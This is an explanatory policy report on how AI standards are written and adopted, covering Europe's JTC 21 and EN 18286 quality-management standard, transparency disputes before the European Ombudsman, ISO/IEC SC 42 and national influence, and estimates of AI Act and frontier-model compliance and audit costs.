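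CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021. It has more than 1,000 experts, the largest membership of any of their technical committees, according to Hennessy and Mügge's *European standardization in flux* (2026). In November 2025 it had 40 standards published or in progress, 31 of them meant to become harmonised standards. Its working group on "operational aspects" drafted EN 18286.

An expert joins through a national standards body, such as Germany's DIN. Each body has a committee of local companies, academics and others that works out the national position. European Commission officials also attend as observers. They can explain the law and warn of problems, but they cannot vote and do not draft. In February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials were registered as observers. In February 2025 about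 a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found faults in their level of detail and in how the standards fitted together.

The draft of EN 18286 was ready for outside review by October 2025, the date on CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025). Anyone can then comment through a national body during the public enquiry. In Germany, DIN (2026) published the draft on 20 February 2026, accepted comments until 20 April and sold copies from €149.80.

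Under the normal procedure, the national bodies then hold a formal vote, in which larger countries' votes carry more weight. Companies have no vote at this stage, so a company that wants to block a text has to win over the national committees of enough countries.

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's decision to list it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Before listing a standard, the Commission checks it against the law. It hires consultants for this under many other laws, but for AI it chose to use its own staff. Their checklist covers, for example, whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether others could reproduce the tests. Under the checklist, a standard should also set requirements for the product rather than for the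 company's competence or resources. That criterion is awkward to apply to EN 18286, which is about how to run a company.

Even after a standard is listed, the European Parliament or a member state can object that it falls short of the law, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the listing.

The process took about three years and five months. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply in August 2026, so the standard would have arrived two months late if the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had not postponed them.

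### What EN 18286 requires

Article 17 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a quality management system. The provider must have written procedures for designing, testing and changing the product, handling data, monitoring the product after sale and reporting serious incidents, with named people accountable for each. EN 18286 sets out how to define, put in place and maintain a quality management system in any industry, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains.

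When a company that sells software for ranking job applications retrains its model, its procedures should establish who approves the change, which tests to repeat and what records to keep. An auditor can check whether the staff followed them. But good procedures do not set a limit on how often the software may wrongly reject a qualified applicant, so a company could keep thorough records and still sell a poor product.

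The European consumer organisation ANEC, which took part in the drafting, notes in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that the standard also addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. But the presumption of conformity covers only Article 17, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). A provider that implements the standard still needs its own evidence that its product meets the Act's other requirements.

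The Official Journal still lacks standards for the other nine areas in the Commission's request:

- risk management
- data quality and governance
- record-keeping
- transparency
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- conformity assessment, the procedure for checking a system against the law

Several of these come much closer than EN 18286 to defining how good a product has to be. The part of the request that was easiest to standardise has therefore come first, and the company in the example still has no official standard for judging its error rate.

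JTC 21 could not simply reuse ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management. The Commission found it unsuitable for Article 17 of the AI Act, partly because its concept of risk was fundamentally different. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can include a threat to the company's own goals, whereas the Act is concerned with harm to other people. In the ISO sense, a lawsuit that costs a firm €1 million is a large risk, while an unfair rejection that the applicant never discovers may be a very small one. Firms that already use the ISO standard need not start again, since the British edition of JTC 21's standard, BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), maps the Act's obligations to their existing systems.

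### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC publish no list of participants. When members use information from outside the official minutes, the code of conduct forbids them to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. Even the Commission says it cannot see whom the experts work for, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed them.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, therefore had to identify members itself. Its *Bias baked in* (2025) found that 55% of the 143 people the group identified worked for companies or consultancies. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives came from American firms. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* reports that the count also included 23 academics (16%) and 13 people from civil society (9%).

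JTC 21's own survey suggests otherwise. Its task group on inclusiveness sent members a questionnaire in March 2025. The Commission says the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. The results are on the committee's platform, which outsiders cannot access.

The two counts may differ mainly in how they classify consultants. In a committee of 100 people with 40 company employees, 15 self-employed consultants and 45 others, industry has 55% of the members if the consultants count as industry, but 60% are outside industry if they count as independents. Which description is fairer depends on who pays the consultants, which is why Corporate Europe Observatory wants them to disclose their clients.

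Neither count is a reliable census. The campaigners could count only the people they could identify. Their total of 143 is a small share of the more than 1,000 experts that Hennessy and Mügge report, although the committee may have been smaller at the time. The questionnaire covered only those who answered it. Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence, because people who write the first draft and attend every meeting shape a text more than those who only receive it.

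When the Ombudsman's inquiry raised the question of openness, CEN and CENELEC pointed to the public enquiry and to efforts beyond what was customary for other standards, including a website and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers. But the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) tells readers that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers them to their national standards body for details.

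A company from outside Europe can take part through a European subsidiary. An American or Chinese developer can have its Dublin staff apply to the Irish standards body and its Munich staff apply to the German one. The committee's platform lists those experts only under the name of the Irish or German body. A multinational with offices in five countries can try to influence five national positions, while a start-up usually has offices in only one country and few people to spare.

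### The price of taking part

Joining the work on a standard is easier than keeping it up. European standards take six years on average to develop, and participants have to read drafts, write comments and attend meetings throughout. If an expert spends one day a week on a standard, or about 45 days a year, and each day costs the employer €800, the total is €36,000 a year before travel, or €108,000 over three years. A large developer can treat this as a cheap way to learn what its regulator will expect, but a charity would need a grant to cover it.

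The EU pays for some participation. On average it gives €1.65 million a year to Small Business Standards, €1.37 million to ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 to the trade union confederation. This money covers their work on all standards, not only those on AI. At €800 a day, the unions' grant would pay for about 457 working days, or roughly two full-time experts for all European standards work. The Commission says that EU funding offsets most of the four organisations' costs, but the organisations still name the length of the process and the cost of taking part as obstacles.

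These organisations have no vote, but they hold some useful positions. Small Business Standards leads the working group that drafted EN 18286, and ANEC has experts in every working group. This is evidence that large technology companies do not simply dictate the texts. However, a working group's leader has to find consensus among its members, so the post gives less control than it might seem to.

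### The complaint and the Ombudsman's decision

In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, that the Commission was letting a closed and unbalanced process produce what amounted to law. It wanted the Commission to make public the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, and to require consultants to declare their clients.

The complaint relied on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and emphasised the Commission's duty to monitor their development. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing such standards, which people otherwise have to buy.

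The European Commission had already told the campaigners in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency was a key principle for the standards bodies. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it accepted that it must monitor the process, but argued that the rulings do not open drafts or minutes to the public because a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal lists it. It added that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

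This is a reasonable reading of the rulings, but it gives the public a right to see the text only after the committee has finished writing it. People can comment during the enquiry, but without the minutes they cannot tell which alternatives the experts rejected or who argued against them.

The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Those rules would bar AI developers' staff, and the committee would lose much of its technical knowledge. That is a strong argument against excluding people with an interest, but it hardly justifies withholding their names, because an engineer can contribute just as much knowledge when everyone knows who employs her.

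In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants, and asked what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness. On 27 November she asked the Commission to increase transparency around the standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). An Ombudsman's findings do not bind the Commission, so the request relies on political pressure.

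### The October 2026 reform proposal

By then the Commission had proposed new rules for standard-setting in general. As The Brussels Times reported in October, the proposal would set clearer deadlines for the standards the Commission requests and cut the average development time from six years to four. The standards bodies would have to ensure that small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities can take part, and meet new transparency and accountability duties. Harmonised standards would be free to read in dedicated repositories. The Parliament and the Council must still approve the proposal.

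Free access to standards would help small firms most. The price of one standard is trivial for a large developer, but a company may need a dozen just to find out what the law requires. Free access would also reduce the income that CEN, CENELEC and their members earn from selling standards, and someone would have to replace that money.

Even four years is slow for AI. A standard begun when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would not have been ready until November 2026. EN 18286 took less time but still missed the original deadline for the duties it supports.

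The proposal therefore also clarifies the Commission's fallback of writing "common specifications" itself when standards are not ready. Article 41 of the AI Act already allows this under certain conditions, and a company that follows such a specification gets a presumption of conformity too. The Commission could also make wider use of outside technical specifications and let other standards organisations contribute where the need is urgent or highly specialised.

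A credible fallback gives the committee a reason to finish, since its members would rather write the rules themselves. It also makes political institutions more clearly responsible for the result. But the Commission has few people for the job. It assigned about a dozen officials to review JTC 21's drafts, and writing 31 standards would take far more work than commenting on them. In February it said it had no plans for common specifications on AI and might issue guidance to fill the gaps instead.

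### Should private committees settle these questions?

The practical argument for delegation is strong. Legislators do not know how to test whether a model resists tampering, and a committee can revise a standard more easily than a parliament can amend a law. The companies that must follow the rules also know which tests are feasible. Few people would want members of parliament to write the standard for a file format or the strength of a cable.

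The AI Act differs from most product laws because it also protects fundamental rights. JTC 21 is working on a standard for managing bias, where technical choices are hard to separate from political ones. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. Software that recommends exactly those 90 people makes no errors, so a test that compares error rates finds no bias. But women are only 80% as likely as men to be recommended, so the software would fail a test that requires at least 90%. If fewer women are qualified because of past discrimination, only the second test detects the effect of that discrimination.

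An engineer can calculate both figures, but calculating them does not determine which kind of equality the law should protect. Hennessy and Mügge argue that the acceptable amount of bias is an ethical question beyond the expertise of standards bodies. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, likewise argues that the Act "effectively delegates political decisions" to these bodies.

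JTC 21 can avoid the political decision of how to measure bias by writing standards that cover only procedures. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes the committee's standards as focused on procedure and documentation, and EN 18286 fits that description. But if the standards only require a company to choose a measure of bias and document it, the company makes the political decision, with even less public scrutiny than a committee would have. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that a separate benchmarking institute could deal with the questions the committee avoids or answers badly.

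The Commission has tried to keep some control. According to Hennessy and Mügge, its officials have been exceptionally involved in the working groups, especially on questions of fundamental rights. Their account relies partly on ten off-the-record interviews, which other researchers cannot check. The Commission's reply does confirm that its officials attend many of the meetings. Hennessy and Mügge warn that heavy intervention could damage the integrity of European standard-setting. Companies may send fewer experts if they expect officials to overrule what the experts negotiate.

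A sensible division of the work would have committees specify how to measure error rates and the Commission publicly set acceptable limits where rights are at stake, through common specifications if necessary. Committees would still make some judgements, because the choice of test data also affects who passes. The case for naming the participants does not depend on this division. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models shows that technical experts can draft AI rules under their own names.

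## Who writes international AI standards?

The national bodies behind Europe's AI standards, such as Germany's DIN, also send experts to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), the worldwide AI committee run jointly by ISO and IEC. SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018. In December 2020, ISO counted six published standards from the committee. By September 2025, it had published 40 documents and was working on another 61, according to its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025).

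### One country, one vote

In September 2025 SC 42 had 49 participating members, which vote, and 26 observers. Each member is a national standards body with one vote, so Ireland's vote counts as much as China's. A draft standard passes if at least two thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. If all 49 participating members voted and nobody else did, 13 reasoned objections would block a draft.

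Close votes seem to be rare. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) treats every decision as unanimous unless it notes otherwise. Much of the influence therefore comes from drafting the text. When the committee takes up a subject, it names an editor and calls for experts. In April 2024, for example, it supported an Indian editor for a project on removing identifying details from training data (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024). National bodies then appoint experts to the working group that writes the standard. Under ISO's rules these experts act in a personal capacity, although their employers often pay for their time. SC 42 has more than 800 such experts.

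The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organisation, runs the secretariat. Wael Diab, an American, has chaired the committee since its creation, and according to ISO his term lasts until the end of 2027. The chair has no extra vote but judges when the members have reached consensus.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 leaves open

SC 42's best-known text is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It is a management-system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs its processes. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) counts 38 controls in it, grouped under nine objectives. A company has to assess the risks of its AI systems, put controls in place, check whether they work and fix those that do not. If a system could seriously affect people, the company must also assess that impact.

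An outside auditor can certify that a company meets ISO/IEC 42001, and since July 2025 a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for these auditors. Countries can also adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard. Australia did so without changes in February 2024, according to Standards Australia's *Spotlight on*.

The standard does not define dangerous capabilities, and it leaves the meaning of high or unacceptable risk to the context, a contract or the law. Suppose two developers have models that find software flaws. One restricts access once its model can spot beginners' mistakes, and the other only once its model can break into a well-defended bank unaided. Both could be certified if they assessed their risks, assigned responsibility to named people and followed their own procedures. As with Europe's EN 18286, customers would learn very little from the certificate about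 what either product can do.

ISO's risk management standards have a similar gap. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares them with the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It finds the standards abstract and not designed for frontier AI. The standards rarely provide for outside testing, and ISO reviews them only every five years.

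But the standards also require things that the companies' frameworks often omit. A company following them has to define risk, justify its criteria, connect its test results to the likelihood and severity of harm, and give risk managers enough resources. Ziosi and colleagues want future standards to combine these requirements with the frameworks' capability thresholds. The two developers in the example could still choose different thresholds, but each would then have to explain its choice in terms that outsiders could compare.

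*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes a more specific standard that would list the simpler abilities a model acquires on the way to a dangerous one. Developers would first seek agreement on this list through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. A committee such as SC 42 could then turn it into an international standard.

SC 42 may be too slow for this. In its 2025 plan, the working group on computational methods scheduled a "potential AGI related topic" for at least five years later. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most tasks.) *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) also says that SC 42's members mostly lack deep expertise in AI. That criticism is fair to the national bodies, which handle standards of every kind, but less fair to the experts they appoint. Government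 AI safety institutes might write standards faster, though *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that others may see them as less legitimate.

### Governments vote at the ITU

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, also works on AI standards. Companies and universities can join its technical groups and submit drafts, but only member states can vote. A government without a large AI industry can therefore take a position there directly, whereas in ISO it depends on its national standards body.

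The difference is large for the United States, whose ISO member is private, but small for China. Zhu points out that a government body, the Standardization Administration, represents China in ISO and IEC.

The ITU also reaches more countries than SC 42. Its 2025 AI summit drew over 11,000 delegates from 170 countries, according to ITU (2025), while SC 42 has 75 members, including observers. But attending a summit takes far less expertise than drafting a standard.

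### How China, the United States and the EU try to shape the texts

In 2024, China's industry ministry issued guidelines that call for at least 50 new national and sector standards on AI by 2026, and for Chinese participation in at least 20 international ones. The Chinese committee that mirrors SC 42 drew more than 400 people from government, industry and academia to its meetings in December 2025, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025).

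In telecommunications, the state also reportedly pays a participation fee of roughly $300,000 for Chinese experts in 3GPP, the partnership that writes mobile-phone standards. Shotaro Nagino, a consultant on economic security, repeats this figure in his chapter of *Technology Standards as Foreign Policy*, a report by Gorman, Kamath and colleagues (2026). Engineers from other countries have to find the money themselves or get it from their employers.

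China does not necessarily plan to follow the international standards it leads. It heads SC 42's project on the risks of generative AI, but experts from Alibaba Cloud who contribute to that project have also drafted a Chinese national standard on the same subject. They used the international draft as a framework but told the December meeting that the international draft's technical specifications were unlikely to suit China. Many of the Chinese experts at the meeting wanted to publish the national standard first.

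The United States relies on companies to develop standards. Since 1982, federal policy has directed agencies to use private-sector standards instead of writing their own, unless this is impractical or conflicts with the law. According to ANSI's *U.S. Participation in ISO Activities* (2025), a private committee called INCITS administers American participation in SC 42's parent committee. INCITS operates under the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association.

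The US government's main technical contribution comes from NIST, which began preparing "zero drafts" in 2025. NIST collects public comments, writes a preliminary text on a subject such as testing AI systems, and offers it to a standards body. The body can change anything in the draft, but its experts no longer have to write the first version themselves. This gives NIST an easy way to influence the wording without having a vote.

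*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that America's decentralised system puts it at a disadvantage in ISO to Europe, whose system is more hierarchical. SC 42 offers little support for this, since Americans hold the chair and the secretariat.

The EU's strength is its number of votes. In 2019 ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 had 22 participating members, 11 of them from countries now in the EU. Those countries can vote differently, but they share an interest in international texts that fit EU law. The Vienna Agreement between ISO and CEN lets the two organisations develop a standard together and vote on it in parallel. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) records that SC 42 set up a group to cooperate in this way with JTC 21, Europe's AI committee. The two committees plan, for example, a joint vote on specifications for AI in safety-critical equipment.

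When an international standard does not meet the EU's legal needs, Europe writes its own, as it did with EN 18286 on quality management. Companies can then face several documents on the same subject. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists three overlapping documents on AI cybersecurity, from ISO and IEC, the European telecommunications institute ETSI, and CEN-CENELEC. They have different legal effects, and following the international one does not by itself give a company a presumption of conformity in Europe.

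### Is China taking over?

China's presence across ISO has grown quickly. It gained 233 secretariat positions between 2013 and 2023, while the United States lost 139 and the United Kingdom lost 86, according to figures from the United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney cited by Nagino. By 2024 China also belonged to more ISO committees than any other country, with 763 memberships. But ISO writes standards for everything from cinematography to railways, so these totals are weak evidence about AI standard-setting.

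In SC 42 itself, China's share is much smaller. The committee's figures are from September 2025 and most of the Chinese ones from December.

| | China | SC 42 as a whole | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed leadership posts | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| Experts | Over 100 | Over 800 | About an eighth |
| Published documents led | 6 | 40 | 15% |
| Projects in development led | 5 | 61 | 8% |

SESEC credits China with three posts, including the head of the data working group, whom SC 42's own plan lists as an American. Even three would be fewer than the four each held by the United States and Ireland. The only post that both lists assign to China is the head of the working group on computational methods, whose previous head was also Chinese. China is among the committee's more active members, but these numbers do not show a takeover.

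A count of proposals does not measure influence either. A government target for taking part in 20 standards rewards volume, and other members can reject a proposal, merge it with another or rewrite it. The resulting documents also differ in importance. Two of the six that China led are technical reports, which provide information and impose no requirements. One of these gives an overview of computing devices for machine learning. Changing a single requirement in ISO/IEC 42001 would probably affect more companies than that entire report, because customers can demand certification to the standard. Proposal counts also miss the influence of an expert who persuades the others to delete a requirement.

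The best-known case of a Chinese company gaining from a standard comes from telecommunications. In 2016, 3GPP had to choose methods for correcting errors in 5G radio signals. Huawei had invested heavily in polar codes and now holds close to two thirds of the patents on them, while Qualcomm and others backed a different method. 3GPP chose polar codes for control signals and the other method for users' data.

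Nagino sees this as China using a standard as a weapon, because competitors such as Qualcomm and Ericsson had to pay licence fees while Huawei sold compliant equipment cheaply. The patents were valuable, but the vote was a compromise, and Huawei's low prices also helped it win customers. Nagino also argues that countries which excluded Huawei from their 5G networks in effect rejected the standard, but equipment from Ericsson and Nokia follows the same standard. A standard on how to organise risk management offers much less scope for patent income, so the 5G case is a poor guide to most of SC 42's work.

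### Standards that spread through software

American companies can also set a standard without going through a committee, by publishing software that others find convenient. They are doing this now with protocols that connect AI agents to tools. An agent that handles refunds, for example, has to look up orders in a database, check a calendar and send emails. Without a common protocol, someone has to write a separate connection between each agent and each tool, so five agents and 20 tools would need 100. A common protocol reduces that to 25, because each agent and each tool connects only to the protocol.

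Anthropic published such a protocol, the Model Context Protocol, in November 2024. Its competitors OpenAI and Google adopted it within months. In December 2025 Anthropic handed it to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software. No national body voted on any of these steps. Meanwhile, SC 42's working group on applications expected to spend up to three years identifying possible projects on agents.

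A protocol's developers decide some things that a regulator might care about, such as how an agent proves its identity and what it may do with a tool. Once thousands of tools use the protocol, changing those decisions becomes expensive. A standards body may then do little more than approve what is already widely used, as ISO did with PDF.

China is drafting nine documents of its own on AI agents. One covers how agents call tools, which is also the main purpose of the American protocol. SESEC reports that after a trial phase the documents may become voluntary national standards or, where warranted, compulsory ones. If China made them compulsory, a foreign company selling agents there might have to support both the Chinese and American systems.

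### Who is missing

In 2019, none of SC 42's participating members came from Africa or Latin America. By 2025, about 25 of its 75 members were developing countries, though these counts include observers, which do not have the same vote as participating members. The leadership has changed less than the membership. South Africa and China each hold one of the 19 listed posts, and rich countries hold the other 17.

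None of the nine plenary meetings with in-person attendance up to 2025 took place in Africa or Latin America. About half of the participants now join online, which saves travel costs but not the experts' time. If following one project took ten working days a year, following all 61 would take 610 days, the work of nearly three full-time specialists. A large technology company can spare them more easily than a small country's standards office, which may have no AI specialist.

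Membership counts overstate participation. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, the World Internet Conference's report, includes participating membership of SC 42 among its criteria for a country's capacity to set standards, but a country can be a participating member without contributing any text to a standard.

A country's absence from a standards committee matters most where conditions differ between countries. For instance, a standard for testing chatbots might assume large collections of written text, which exist for English and Chinese but not for many African languages. Objections would go to SC 42's group on natural language processing, which the committee's only South African officer jointly leads. If nobody objects, WTO rules may still lead governments to base their product rules on the standard, even when their experts never saw the draft.

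## What does compliance cost?

A company that stays out of standards committees still has to obey the rules that rely on their work. It pays for tests, staff and security, and may lose sales while compliance delays a new model's release. Some of these costs are the same for a company of any size, while others grow with its sales or the number of models it releases.

| Cost | What it covers | How it grows |
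|---|---|---|
| Capability testing | Evaluators' time and computing power | With the number of models and major updates |
| Safety staff | Writing the safety framework, assessing risks, reporting incidents | Mostly fixed |
| Protection of model weights | Securing the trained parameters against theft | Mostly fixed, plus an amount for each data centre that holds a copy, so partly with sales |
| Documentation | Technical records and training-data summaries | With the number of models |
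| Legal work | Finding out which rules apply and what they require | Fixed for each jurisdiction |
| Outside audit | Independent checks of a model or a whole company | With the number of models if each needs its own audit, otherwise mostly fixed |
| Delayed release | Profit lost while a finished model waits | With sales |

The EU's extra duties for models with systemic risk involve most of these costs. But the cost of a rule is only what a company spends beyond what it would have spent anyway. A developer that already tests its models for cyberattack capabilities pays little extra when a law requires the same test. Much of the disagreement over cost estimates is about how much of the required work companies already do.

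### The price of one high-risk system

The best-known cost estimates for the AI Act concern high-risk systems and predate the final law. They come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo et al., 2021), which the Brussels think tank CEPS led for the European Commission. The study divided each requirement into activities, estimated the hours for each from standard tables that the German statistical office uses to calculate the cost of regulation, and then checked the results with experts and companies.

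Renda and colleagues give the example of an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. Compliance adds €29,277 a year, or about 17% of the development cost: €10,733 for robustness and accuracy, €7,764 for human oversight, €4,390 for record-keeping, €3,627 for information for users and €2,763 for work on training data. They expected the total to be around 36% lower by 2025, because companies would do some of the work anyway and get better at the rest. That would leave about €18,700, or 11% of the development cost.

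Certification by outside examination would cost an extra €16,800 to €23,000 for a single system. A company that instead sets up a quality management system, the subject of Europe's EN 18286 standard, would pay €193,000 to €330,000 at the start and €71,400 a year to maintain it. For a company whose only product cost €170,000, the set-up alone would cost more than the product. Spread over ten products, it would cost at most €33,000 per product.

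Renda and colleagues left out fees for outside lawyers and consultants because these vary so much between companies. The omission probably matters most for small firms, which rarely have their own compliance lawyers. Renda and colleagues also warned that qualified certifiers were very scarce, so early prices could be much higher.

### How €29,277 became €31 billion

Within months, the figures were part of a political argument. Benjamin Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a press release from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, also claimed that a small or mid-sized firm using a high-risk system could face costs of up to €400,000.

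CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) traced the €31 billion to the 17% figure, which Mueller had apparently applied to all European spending on AI. The study had assumed that only 10% of AI systems would be high-risk, and that many companies already met some of the requirements. Counting only the high-risk 10% reduces €31 billion to €3.1 billion, and subtracting a further 36% for requirements already met leaves about €2 billion.

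The €400,000 was probably the sum of the highest set-up cost (€330,000) and one year's maintenance (€71,400). CEPS objected that only a company with no quality management system would pay the full amount. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports both sides. Mueller defended counting the cost of the system, while Commission staff called this misleading because most companies that make AI systems already had one. The staff's argument is convincing for a maker of medical devices, which needs such a system anyway, but much less so for a start-up with a dozen employees. €400,000 is a fair reading of the study as a first-year maximum for a firm starting from nothing, but it is far too high as a typical cost.

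A 2022 paper on the website of Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, applied the figure to an average small European company with a turnover of €10 million and a profit of €1 million. The company's profit would fall by 40% in the first year, when it sets up the system. Over five years, set-up and maintenance would cost €687,000, or about 14% of profit in that period, which is still a heavy burden.

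The paper also criticised the study for using one standard wage, since AI specialists earn much more. This is a good objection, but it changes the result less than the dispute over quality management does. The company's own labour accounts for €10,977 of the €29,277 annual cost, so doubling it would raise the total to about €40,000. Higher pay for newly hired staff would add somewhat more.

The old figures are still cited despite the correction. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats both the €400,000 and the 17%, though as upper limits and only for affected systems. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* still uses the €31 billion in its headline. It also cites a 2025 study by the German AI Association, an industry group with an interest in lighter rules, that puts the operating cost at €300,000 a year, including more than €200,000 for certification. That total is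 over four times the annual maintenance cost in the CEPS study.

### Estimates for frontier models

Official figures are scarcer for frontier models. The Commission does not appear to have published a cost estimate for the Code of Practice, nor do California and New York appear to have published estimates for their frontier AI laws. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, EU officials say that companies following the code may have lower administrative costs than those that prove compliance in other ways.

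The most detailed estimate comes from The Future Society, an advocacy group. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) calculated the cost per model under the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, which the group considered the strictest version under negotiation.

| Training computation | Internal tests | Outside tests | Documentation and quality management | Total | Share of investment in the model |
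|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | €0.36 million | €0.10 million | €0.36 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | €0.48 million | €0.14 million | €0.36 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | €0.64 million | €0.41 million | €0.36 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

For the smallest model, the group assumed that five extra employees, paid San Francisco salaries, would spend three months on internal tests. It assumed the tests would take a third longer for every tenfold increase in computation. From the first row to the last, the investment grows 33-fold while the compliance cost less than doubles, so the percentage falls steeply.

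Most of the documentation figure is €330,000 for a quality management system, which the group took from the Commission's 2021 assessment. Opponents of the Act had used the same figure to argue that compliance was ruinous for small firms, and The Future Society used it to argue that compliance was negligible for large ones. Both claims can be true because the cost is fixed regardless of a firm's size.

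The percentages are low partly because the group counts the full price of the chips as investment, although a developer can reuse them for later models. The European Commission said in December 2024 that training a model at the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold cost tens of millions of euros. If training cost €30 million, the €0.98 million for compliance would be 3.3% of that, about eight times the published share. If cheaper chips then cut the training cost to €3 million, the same compliance work would add about a third. A threshold based on computation does not change when chips get cheaper, so compliance could become a significant burden for models that are cheap to train.

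In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) likewise expected compliance to be a small fraction of development costs. He reasoned that companies able to afford frontier training can also afford scrutiny, and he expected training runs to cost billions of dollars soon. On a $1 billion run, even $10 million of compliance work would be 1% of the training cost. The argument is sensible for the largest developers, but Belfield did not estimate the cost of compliance.

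### What an audit would cost

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of outside audit and gives price estimates that it describes as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | What the auditors can see | Estimated price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | The model's answers and visible reasoning, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
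| 2 | Several months | Also samples of training logs, records of computing use, safety documents and staff across the company | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | Also the inside of every model, and any process or decision | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Also the hardware, with unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year |

After three weeks of tests, a level 1 auditor might report no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. Level 2 auditors repeat some of the company's own tests and can catch it reporting only the favourable results. Finding a large training run the company has hidden requires a level 3 audit. Brundage and colleagues consider level 3 very difficult today, and level 4 is not yet feasible.

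Level 1 is the recommended minimum for all frontier AI, and level 2 is the recommended near-term goal for the most advanced developers. A company that released four systems a year and bought a level 1 audit for each would pay $1.2 million to $2.4 million. A level 2 audit also examines how the company works as a whole, so part of its cost would not rise with every release.

For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, The Future Society allowed €140,000 for outside tests, roughly half the lowest price of a level 1 audit. Several contributors to the audit paper work for organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research. They know the work well, but their employers would gain from a rule requiring more of it. Prices may fall as auditors automate their tests, or rise if few firms are qualified to run them.

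### Hours of paperwork

The only official US estimate of compliance costs for frontier developers comes from a proposed rule that never took effect. The Commerce Department published the rule in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). It would have required quarterly reports on training plans, protection of model weights and safety test results. A company that no longer met the criteria would still have had to file seven reports confirming that nothing had changed.

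The department expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total, spread over at most 15 companies. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) gives this as 333 hours per company. California used a lawyer's wage of $100.61 an hour when it assessed separate privacy rules. At that rate, the reports would cost each company about $33,500 a year.

Trade groups called the estimate far too low. One of them, CCIA (2024), wanted companies to report only once or twice a year. The head of a payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500, but her firm does not develop frontier models.

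Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, instead asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours for the first year, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. He later applied a similar method to New York's RAISE Act in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* and got 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At the same lawyer's wage, the first year would cost roughly $108,000 to $283,000. The bill at the time also required regular outside audits, and New York has since amended it.

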